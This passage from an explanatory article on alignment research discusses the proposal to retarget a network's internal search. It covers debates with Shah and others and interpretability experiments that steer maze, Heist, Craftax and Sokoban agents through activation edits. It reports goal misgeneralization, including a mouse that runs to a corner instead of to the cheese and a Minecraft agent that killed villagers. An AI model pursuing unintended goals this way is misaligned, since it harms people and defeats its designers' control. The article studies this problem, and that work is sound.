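But "promising" here means likely to win. The heuristic might keep a move that sacrifices two pawns to force checkmate and discard a quiet move that protects both. If an engineer changes only the final scoring rule, the program will still examine the same 59,049 sequences, which leave out the quiet move, and choose the one that keeps the most pawns. If the engineer also removes the heuristic, the program will examine every move but won't be able to search nearly as far ahead.

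Stockfish can also use endgame tables, which record the outcome, with best play, of positions with only a few pieces left. The best moves for winning may give up pawns, and Xu points out that someone would have to recompute the tables for the new goal.

He thinks such losses multiply, so a general algorithm may be unable to compete at all. He compares random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Shuffling ten cards until they happen to fall in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 25 comparisons. For the same reason, he argues, a system that has a concept of human values may still be bad at estimating how its actions would affect them in the long run. It would need good heuristics for this, and finding them might take a separate learning process as long as the first.

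Wentworth's maze heuristic is a partial answer. Some of what makes Stockfish fast would survive a change of target, such as its rules for how pieces move and which ones are under attack. Its judgement of who is winning would be much less useful. How much competence an edited system keeps depends on how much of its knowledge is tied to its original goal, which probably depends on its training. Stockfish has only ever had one goal, whereas a system that had pursued thousands of different targets would have had less opportunity to build its shortcuts around any one of them.

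Other commenters made a similar point about generality. They granted that narrow systems would be specialised but argued that the most dangerous ones would have to handle many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Xu answered that general ability can be very uneven, as in humans, who can pursue almost any goal but are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. One commenter would accept an AI that pursued human values inefficiently if it did so well enough and faced little competition from unedited systems. Xu expected the efficiency gap to matter even under moderate competition.

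Another suggestion was that if researchers could detect a search and read its target, they could restart training when the target was wrong and adjust the training process until the right target emerged. The new system would learn heuristics suited to its goal, but this approach would require more training.

The chess example also shows that it can be unclear what belongs in a goal slot. After the edit, the scoring rule favours pawns, but the choice of moves to examine still favours winning. An analyst could say that Stockfish now has the goal of keeping pawns but plans poorly for it, or that winning is still part of its goal. Both descriptions fit because a goal-specific heuristic can count as part of the goal or part of the planner. So if an edited network pursues its new goal poorly, that doesn't show that it had no goal slot. A fairer test would compare it with a network trained on the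 new goal from the start, then check whether a little more training closes the gap.

### How much of the work does the search do?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems we care about will contain retargetable search. He thinks this idea makes a very specific claim about how intelligence works and has only weak arguments for it. He also argues that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in how it came up with those plans.

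Shah and Wentworth realized as they talked that they had been imagining different systems. Shah was thinking of a network that is one big search, with a single objective and a model of the world. He saw no reason for training to keep such a search general, since it would only serve one goal and could be faster with heuristics built for that goal. Wentworth was thinking of a system that uses search as a subroutine and gives it new problems as they come up.

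Shah didn't think the second kind was a mesa-optimizer, because he couldn't see what its mesa-objective would be. He thought another part of the system would formulate the subgoals and decide what to search for next, so most of the alignment work would be in that part. He asked whether the proposal was to remove that part and hard-code a concept such as "human values" in its place. He also asked why, if that wouldn't cripple the system, training wouldn't already have hard-coded the concept of reward.

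Wentworth replied that the search does much of the work of forming subgoals when it calls itself, and that only the outermost call needs a new target. Shah accepted that a trained program could have this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, though he was unsure where its concepts would be. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

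Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even if they could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, but expected the result to pursue one target so single-mindedly that it would be quite unlike a normal human. He added that most people rarely use their general search and mostly act on cached answers. That concession helps Shah, because changing the target of a search that people rarely use would have little effect on what they do.

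Shah also preferred the complicated schemes because they could benefit from even crude interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's answers, and a crude tool could help one of them point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesising pathogens. Retargeting needs tools good enough to find the search, identify the concept and rewrite the connection between them. Wentworth agreed that the cruxes were whether tools would be good enough and whether retargetable search exists.

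A commenter who works on brain-like AI noted that the search process need not arise by chance. Programmers could build a model-based system, find a concept in its world model, and manually assign that concept a high or low value. This would avoid much of Shah's first objection, but they would still need to find the right concept and keep the system safe until it had learned that concept.

### Pointing at a fuzzy concept

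Even if the search exists and the engineer finds a concept that looks right, that concept may become ambiguous as the network learns more. One critic of the proposal compares this to answering an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. His question is about something that matters, but "soul" is a poor way of referring to it. A yes or no might help him for now, but if he later learned about nervous systems and theories of welfare, he would have to decide which of the new concepts he had meant all along.

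A network can be in the same position, because training refines a concept only as far as the task requires. If the only yellow object in the mazes is cheese, the mouse may have one concept that covers both cheese and yellow blocks. An engineer who writes that concept into the goal slot will see the mouse run to the cheese every time. If the mouse later learns to tell the two apart, the goal slot might end up pointing to cheese, yellow things, or both, and the earlier tests would not show which.

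The edit can only use concepts the network already has, even if the engineer knows exactly what cheese is. The critic suggests including the target in the training signal at every step, so that the network refines the relevant concept as it becomes more capable. This requires a good specification of the target from the start and gives up some of the simplicity that made retargeting attractive.

One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that concepts like love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours, so an AI might never form them in the way the first assumption requires. Wentworth partly allowed for this in 2022 by ranking "user intention" above "human values", but a user's intentions often involve love and humour too.

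### What has happened to the proposal since

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (December 2022), Wentworth wrote that he had moved from aiming directly at human values to finding out empirically which targets an AI's internal concepts can express. His candidates included human values, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) and imitation of humans.

A year later, *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) still ended with retargeting the search but focused mainly on understanding concepts. Wentworth imagined trying the strategy with ROME, a technique that changes a stored fact, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, through a small edit to the weights. He expected this to be unreliable because the edited components tend to represent several things at once. He attributed that problem to researchers choosing a convenient unit, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and assuming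 that the network's concepts come in those units.

Wentworth also responded to Armstrong's work on ambiguous goals. He had met a similar problem when he searched for a simple probabilistic model inside equations for how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The calculation was extremely unstable because the model could be matched to the equations in too many ways. He concluded that the usual definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing. One such constraint may be that the variables in an agent's world model must correspond to real things in its environment.

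That constraint could help tell modules X and Y apart in the corridor example, since only one of them might track where the food really is. It wouldn't rule out the mouse that hates cheese and plans badly, because that mouse has accurate beliefs about the maze. Retargeting can partly avoid this ambiguity. An engineer who writes "exit" into the slot can watch whether the mouse approaches or avoids the exit, and reverse the edit if necessary.

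In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth was also more cautious about the second assumption. He wrote that a theory of abstraction would remove the main obstacle to retargeting if many trained systems turned out to develop general-purpose search. If they didn't, he thought the theory would still make interpretability much more powerful. Researchers later traced planning through a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban and said they had found a mesa-optimizer, so the assumption can at least be tested in small systems.

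Some search now happens outside the weights. When OpenAI's o-series models began to use large amounts of computation on each answer, one commenter described this as generating many ideas and discarding the bad ones. Such a search would be easy to retarget by changing the prompt or the program that evaluates the ideas. But the model that generates the ideas would stay the same, so Shah's point about where the intelligence lies would still apply.

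At the end of 2025, retargeting was still the last step of Wentworth's plan, and he described natural abstraction as the main obstacle. In the comments, a critic rejected the idea that a mind has an "ultimate goal slot". The critic argued that values are spread messily across a whole mind, and that changing them precisely may be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. The critic asked what edit could make a person prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life there. Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having different goals, and that their plans for those goals are not much worse than their plans for their real ones. Over short periods, at least, the ability to plan seems largely independent of the goal.

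The critic accepted this for a ten-minute task, but not for someone left alone on an island for 50 years to solve a problem in number theory. That person would eventually wonder why they were working on it, and an edit that stopped them from wondering would probably also damage the open-ended curiosity they needed to solve it. After several hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if losing most of the person's effort was acceptable. A mouse in a maze never has to ask why it is doing the task, so redirecting one tests the claim about ten minutes much better than the one about 50 years.

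## Experiments that redirect maze-solving networks

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tried to redirect a neural network trained to move a simulated mouse through mazes. They edited the network's activations as it ran, without changing its weights. The network, which has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights, was one of a set that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study how agents behave outside their training conditions.

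### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. A network earned 10 points when its mouse reached the cheese, which also ended the run. The networks differed only in where the cheese could be. For the first network, it was always on the top right square. For the second, it could be on any open square of the top right 2 × 2 block, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 × 5 network, which receives a small picture of the whole maze at every step and has no memory of earlier steps.

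By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every run. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ran past it to the top right corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system skilfully pursues something its designers did not intend once conditions change. It differs from ordinary failure because the mouse could still navigate well enough to reach the corner. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same tendency to move towards the top right in a maze-solving agent, even when the maze contained no explicit goal.

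The 1 × 1 network was trained with the cheese always in the corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. The 5 × 5 case is odder because reaching the corner block earned nothing unless the mouse then found the cheese among the block's 25 squares. One participant in the discussion of Mini and colleagues' original post took this as support for shard theory, the view that training gives an agent several goals, each active in particular circumstances.

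To see whether the choice of destination was predictable, the researchers looked at decision squares, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. They ran 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square, as well as those with cheese in the familiar 5 × 5 block. In the remaining 5,239, always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A logistic regression, which converts several measurements into a probability, was right 82.4 percent of the time. It used three distances:

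- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is surprising, since an efficient cheese-seeker would respond to the number of steps and ignore how close the cheese is through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness helps trigger cheese-seeking. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Leaving out this distance lowers the regression's accuracy only to 81.7 percent. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, the distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

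The distance between the cheese and the corner matters much more. Leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9 percent. In one maze the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it won't walk two squares for cheese farther away from it.

These figures show that the mouse's destination depends on the circumstances, but they are weaker evidence that it has two goals. A mouse that wanted only cheese would produce much the same figures if it was bad at noticing cheese far from the corner and went to the corner whenever it noticed none. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers had to examine how the network represents the cheese.

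### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

They compared activations for the same maze with and without cheese, at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, inspected the affected channels by eye and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations around the cheese and negative activations elsewhere. When he moved the cheese, the positive patch moved too. The team eventually identified eleven channels that did this.

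The channels' resemblance to a map of the cheese is only a correlation, so the team tested them by resampling, a form of activation patching that replaces their values with values from a maze with different walls. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese were in that place in the first maze.

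Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases. Using values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 percent. The cheese's position is therefore a large part of what the channels contribute, but they seem to carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese's position did not.

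A second measure is less flattering. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese changes the effect of the first group but not the second. However, about 70 percent of the first group's effect remains when the cheese stays in the same place. Mini and colleagues say they expected a clearer result. They suspect that they selected channels with unusually strong effects of every kind, and they note that an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

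The channels differ in their effects. Editing channel 88 affects the mouse in much the same way as editing channel 55, but channel 42 matters only in certain parts of the maze.

### Moving the target by hand

The researchers then added their own mark to channel 55 by setting one activation to 5.5 at each step and leaving the layer's other 32,767 unchanged. The channel's 16 × 16 grid is coarser than the 25 × 25 maze, so the mark indicates a small area rather than an exact square. In many mazes, the mouse went to that area and ignored the real cheese. In others, it ignored the mark, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

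To measure the effect, the researchers took the shortest route from the start to a target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

For a route of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and *P*, its cube root, is about 0.71. Taking the root makes long and short routes comparable.

On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, *P* averaged 0.647 over all open squares when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are per-step averages, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong move only 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6 percent of the time. The mouse could also arrive after a detour, which this measure does not count.

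Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore also use the cheese's position in ways that bypass the eleven channels, and the researchers had not found them.

The location of the target made a large difference. After an edit, *P* was around 0.9 for squares on the path from the mouse's starting square to the top right corner. It was below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from that path, though still higher than without the edit. One team member guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left roughly half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time.

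These results are mixed on separability. When an edit works, the mouse follows the corridors to a destination the experimenters chose, so it can still find a route. But Wentworth's retargeting proposal requires a goal slot that works for any square, and this one works best for squares the mouse was already inclined to pass through. Part of this limit comes from the network rather than the edit, since the mouse also neglects real cheese in awkward places.

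### Two vectors that work in only one direction

The team's other method was to add steering vectors. Let *A*(*m*, *c*, *x*) be the activations at the same layer for maze *m*, with the cheese at *c* and the mouse at *x*. Let *x*₀ be the starting square and ∅ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector is

*v* = *A*(*m*, *c*, *x*₀) − *A*(*m*, ∅, *x*₀).

The researchers added α*v* to the activations at every step. If α is −1, the edited activations on the starting square are exactly those of a maze without cheese. They may not match on other squares, because the vector stays fixed while the mouse moves.

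In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no noticeable effect. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the vector did not work simply by disrupting the network.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector blinds the mouse to cheese in one place. Adding it would then do little, because the mouse can already see the cheese. This idea fits two other results. With the vector subtracted, the mouse in many mazes moved just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the picture. And a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If subtracting the vector had reduced a general appetite for cheese, the position should not have mattered. But blindness isn't the full explanation,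 since in a few mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led the mouse to move differently.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, built a second vector for the top right corner. He opened a corridor in a maze so that the mouse could get closer to the extreme corner of the grid, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from those on the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse all the way to the corner in mazes where it usually stopped short. Half the strength sometimes gave a weaker pull, and 20 times the strength ruined the mouse's behaviour. Subtracting the vector did almost nothing, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

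The team guesses that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. A different account would explain both asymmetries. The cheese vector stands for something already in the maze, so removing it takes away a signal, while adding it again has little effect. The corner vector stands for an open corridor that the maze lacks, so it can add a signal but has none to remove. On this account, both vectors change what the network represents about the maze and leave the mouse's goal unchanged.

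One of Turner's transfer tests supports this reading. A corner vector from a small maze drew the mouse in a large maze to the middle instead of the corner. Small mazes are surrounded by padding in the grid, so their top right corner may fall near the middle of a large maze. A signal meaning "open corner at this position" would therefore send the mouse to the middle, whereas a stronger desire for corners should have sent it to the large maze's own corner. No one has tested this explanation directly.

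When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner found that the cheese vector also worked on the sister networks, with two exceptions. It did not work on the 1 × 1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese, and the result was ambiguous for the 2 × 2 network, which rarely does.

### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a desire?

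A reader of the original post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it could simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief.

One of the team replied that changing the mouse's representation of the cheese's location counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" he meant the whole computation that draws the mouse to some part of the maze, where that part depends on the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. He added that every motivation must eventually reduce to steps that don't look motivational, and that people will find this strange the first few times they see it. Another reply was that channels 42 and 88 could each be the perceptual gate to a separate small cheese-seeking computation, since they seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly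 different conditions.

The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts but thought the distinction still mattered for control. Someone can move a simple mouse by giving it a false belief. It would be hard to work out which false belief would lead a more intelligent agent with complicated plans to, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts that people can edit to reliably control even such an agent. The team member agreed, and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations than in retargeting advanced systems.

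Both sides can therefore accept every measurement, but they disagree about what to call the marked square, as in the earlier example of two modules with swapped tags. The remaining question is what evidence could settle this disagreement.

What a person does on arrival often shows whether they had the wrong address or wanted to be there. A man looking for a restaurant leaves if he finds a launderette, while a man who wanted to be at that address stays. The mouse can't provide this evidence. It has no memory, so it can't compare what it finds with what it expected, and the researchers renew the mark at every step. Each training run also ended at the cheese, so the mouse never learned to do anything after arriving.

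A better test would give the mouse a second use for the same information. For example, a game could award points for reaching the cheese when a lamp is white and for staying away from it when the lamp is red. After training, a researcher edits the channel that tracks the cheese so that it marks a square on the left. If the channel represents a belief about where the cheese is, the mouse goes left under the white lamp and avoids the left under the red one. If the channel represents a destination, the mouse goes left under both. The researcher might not even need the edit, because a destination channel would mark a safe square instead of the cheese whenever the lamp was red.

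Langosco's mouse was trained without a lamp, so training did not push the later layers to use the cheese's position for anything except reaching the cheese. The belief and desire readings therefore predict the same walk, whatever value a researcher writes into the channel. More precise measurements would not help, because the network may contain no fact that would make one reading right and the other wrong. Retraining the mouse with a lamp would create such a fact, but only in the retrained network.

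Channel 55 marks the cheese even in places where the mouse tends to ignore it. This favours the belief reading, because a channel that held the mouse's current destination should mark the corner when the mouse is going there. A defender of the desire reading can answer that the channel holds one of two competing desires, and that the desire for the corner is stronger in those mazes. That answer is consistent with the observation, but it implies that something else in the network determines which desire prevails.

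Another commenter was fairly sure that subtracting the cheese vector stops the mouse from seeing the cheese, and proposed a way to find the layer where the mouse starts planning its moves. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would trivially hide it. Researchers could repeat the subtraction at later and later layers, and planning would have begun at the layer where it stopped working.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. The sum of this channel's activations is high when the way to the cheese is up. In mazes like those used in training, a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was placed elsewhere and the sum passed 30, the way to the cheese was usually not up, but the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time.

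The project's author then put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up rarely helps. The normal mouse found it in 40 percent of them. With channel 121 set to zero, it found the cheese in 52 percent. Other channels in the layer seem to stand for right, left or down.

By this stage the network has combined the cheese, the corner and the walls into a direction. If channel 55 holds a belief, the matching desire might lie somewhere between the two layers, but neither study identified one. The mouse's taste for cheese may consist only of the weights that turn a marked location into "up" or "right". An analyst who looked only at channel 121 could even adopt the greedy account, in which the mouse likes certain moves.

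The same ambiguity appears outside mazes. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a collection of Minecraft agents for interpretability research, describes how an earlier OpenAI agent killed villagers who were standing under leaves. It calls this a striking case of goal misgeneralization, but also says that the agent mistook the villagers for tree trunks. Under the second description, the agent misperceived the villagers but still had its goal of chopping wood.

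### Three keys and a gem

A network that must pursue several targets in turn might show more clearly how a target is set. In 2026, researchers at the University of Cape Town studied a network trained on Heist, a game from the same family as the maze. The agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the matching locks and reach a gem. The network had only five convolutional layers and played almost perfectly.

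The agent's choices look partly habitual, like those of a rat that keeps turning left after the water is gone. When the researchers removed every lock, the agent could walk straight to the gem without any keys, but it still took the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded the activations along the same walk. The same channels responded to all four, although the researchers had expected separate channels for separate targets, as the cheese channels might suggest. The channels' average activations rose and fell together across objects, with correlations of about 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next, but their levels differed, so a channel might be consistently more active for one key than for another.

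If the activation level indicates the target, shifting it should change the target. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 raised the share of runs in which the agent took the green key first to 94 percent. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 percent. The agent still found its way through the maze in most runs, though with the largest shifts it more often collected nothing. Steering vectors like those used on the mouse gave much poorer control.

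The researchers found an explanation by following the activations through whole games. Activations were strongly negative in regions the agent still had to visit, and jumped towards zero when it collected the object there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end.

The researchers tested this by holding the activations in chosen regions of the maze at zero (clamping). The agent avoided those regions even though nothing blocked its way. When the researchers clamped three arms of the cross, it went to the fourth every time. They then shuffled the objects between the arms, and the agent avoided a clamped arm whatever it contained. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

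The researchers describe the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing later targets. The clamping result fits the first description better. If the negative values were suppressing a later target, removing them should have drawn the agent to that arm, but the agent stayed away.

The researchers also tried to attract the agent by setting one position in a channel to a high value, but these results are harder to interpret. Most of the values that worked were higher than 99.9 percent of ordinary activations, and an edit that large may affect the network in a way that never happens in a real game. Clamping to zero is better evidence because these channels are often zero. The uniform shift falls between the two as evidence, since it imitates a later stage of the game but may not do so the way the network normally would.

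### A goal slot or a place in a routine?

The edit that switched the agent from blue to green may have changed the network's representation of how far the game has progressed, rather than its goal of collecting the keys in a fixed order. The agent always goes for green after blue, and adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those of a game in which the blue key is already gone. The edit might still satisfy an engineer who only wanted the agent to fetch the green key.

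If the level marks progress, larger shifts should make the agent pursue the green key, the red key and the gem in turn. Results from an earlier layer give this some support. Adding 0.30 there made the agent take the red key first in 75 percent of runs, and adding 0.40 produced a small surge of runs, about 12 percent, in which it went for the gem. The last convolutional layer fits less well, because the agent went for the red key when the researchers subtracted. They suggest that the signal may wrap around, but they aren't sure. They also couldn't predict which number would select which object, though one would hope to be able to with a proper goal slot.

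Clamping rules places out, and the agent goes to what is left, so clamping doesn't provide a slot either. The belief-or-desire problem also applies here, since an agent will stay out of an arm whether it thinks the arm is empty or no longer cares what is in it.

Keeping the shift on after the agent had taken the green key, with the blue key still in the maze, could help to separate the two accounts. An agent with "green key" in its goal slot would have nothing left to look for, while one following a routine would probably continue to the red key. A stronger test would be to send the agent somewhere outside the routine, such as an empty corridor, or to make it collect the objects in reverse order. Mini and colleagues were able to send their mouse to bare floor by writing a mark there, so the simpler network was easier to retarget in that respect.

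*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looked for a slot in a less scripted setting. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 5 million weights. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which it could fight monsters, gather materials and make tools in many different orders. The researcher trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would gather, craft or achieve next. These probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on only the raw observation. Using the directions from the activation probes as steering vectors did not give the agent new goals.

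Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, each on a single reward such as killing cows or making torches, then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the copy at the new task. The researcher could mostly combine transplants for two tasks, and the agent then pursued both.

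This is a kind of retargeting, but each new goal required training first, and the resulting weights worked only for that goal and closely related ones, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. The researcher thinks the agent has reflexes for particular goals, which the transplants strengthen, but no general process of long-term reasoning that could be given a new target. A component that can be given any target may exist only in networks that work out a plan before they move.

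## A Sokoban network whose planning was traced in its weights

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Players therefore need to plan before they move. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

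In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues showed that a network with no built-in world model or search procedure could learn to play much as a planning program does. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), comes in several sizes. The one that later researchers analysed has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times, called ticks, before every move. Unlike the maze-solving mouse, this network has a memory, because activations from one tick feed into the next, even across moves. Each layer applies its 3 × 3 grids of weights, called kernels, in the same way at every square, so each application carries information only to neighbouring squares.

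In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy with about 1.29 million weights and released it for others to study. The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network first showed signs of planning when researchers gave it extra time to compute before acting. In each of these "thinking steps", they show it the opening position and ignore the move it chooses. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. Near the start of a level, the agent also often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to take six thinking steps first, about 75 percent of these early circles disappeared,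 so the agent had apparently been using them to gain computing time. Something other than a plan might still have been improving during that time, and researchers could only find out what by examining the activations.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that a DRC agent would store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never.

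The picture of the board shows neither, since both depend on what the agent does later. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square, yet did far better than a probe trained on the picture. Including the neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests the network stores its plans for each square in the activations at that square.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows over the whole board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. When the agent had five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later moves more and more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking time at about the stage when the probes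 began to work well.

To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits at the third layer succeeded in 98.8 percent of the walking levels and 80.6 percent of the pushing levels.

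Control vectors of similar size, taken from untrained probes, succeeded in 27.8 percent of the short-route levels and 4.1 percent of the pushing levels. The first figure varied greatly between random probes, perhaps because many kinds of disturbance can keep the agent off a short route. The pushing levels therefore give the cleaner comparison.

Results were more mixed on harder levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the direction of a box on difficult standard puzzles, the agent followed the edit 49.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions, excluded pushes that would obviously ruin the level, and counted success in any remaining direction. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time, or 20.7 percent by the more generous measure. This is probably because the agent usually walks wherever it must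 to make the next push, so its route depends on the routes of the boxes.

None of these edits changed what the agent was trying to achieve, since the boxes still ended up on targets. Once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. The plan is therefore a poor candidate for the agent's goal. If a goal is stored anywhere, it should be in whatever makes the network rebuild one plan rather than another.

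A recent experiment partly tests whether other investigators would find the same plan. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld Bush and colleagues' results. Chung was an author of both papers. On average the teams rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings, or 75.8 percent. They were best at finding concepts with probes and worse at using them to change behaviour, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. Other AI research systems, with matched experiment time, rediscovered between 6.1 and 19.2 percent. Judging by their records, these systems probably chose unsuitable things to probe for early on and never corrected the mistake. Probing results depend heavily on what the investigator thinks to look for, which is one reason to study the weights as well.

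### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, did this for the released network. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will go right. Twenty path channels track boxes, ten track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

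Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves up to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the second push then transfers to a short-term channel.

The kernels that read the picture start the plan by switching on a few path squares in front of each box and a few more leading up to each target. Other kernels then extend each fragment one square at a time. One type copies a "right" activation to the next square on the right, which extends a path forward from a box, and another copies it to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. Other kernels start a turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight, so a path tends to run straight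 until a wall or target stops it by adding negative numbers that cancel the next extension.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a straight kernel passes on 80 percent of the activation it receives, so a path that has grown 15 squares has 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent, of its original strength. Plans in the real network also fade with distance, and it fails on simple zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 squares wide. In the simplified example, each square would now pass on 96 percent, leaving 54 percent after 15 squares. With a factor of 1.4, each square would pass on more than it received. When the researchers used that factor on a very large level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

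When a path reaches a dead end, the network has to abandon part of its plan. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight on or turn. It goes straight, meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. The second wall produces a strong negative activation, which the extension kernels carry back along the path. The failed branch weakens, the turn at the junction becomes the stronger option, and the new branch meets the path growing from the box.

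The researchers tested this account by making the negative activations at the wall positive. The network's plan then went straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 percent of the time in the short-term channels. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the other uses of negative activations in the short-term channels.

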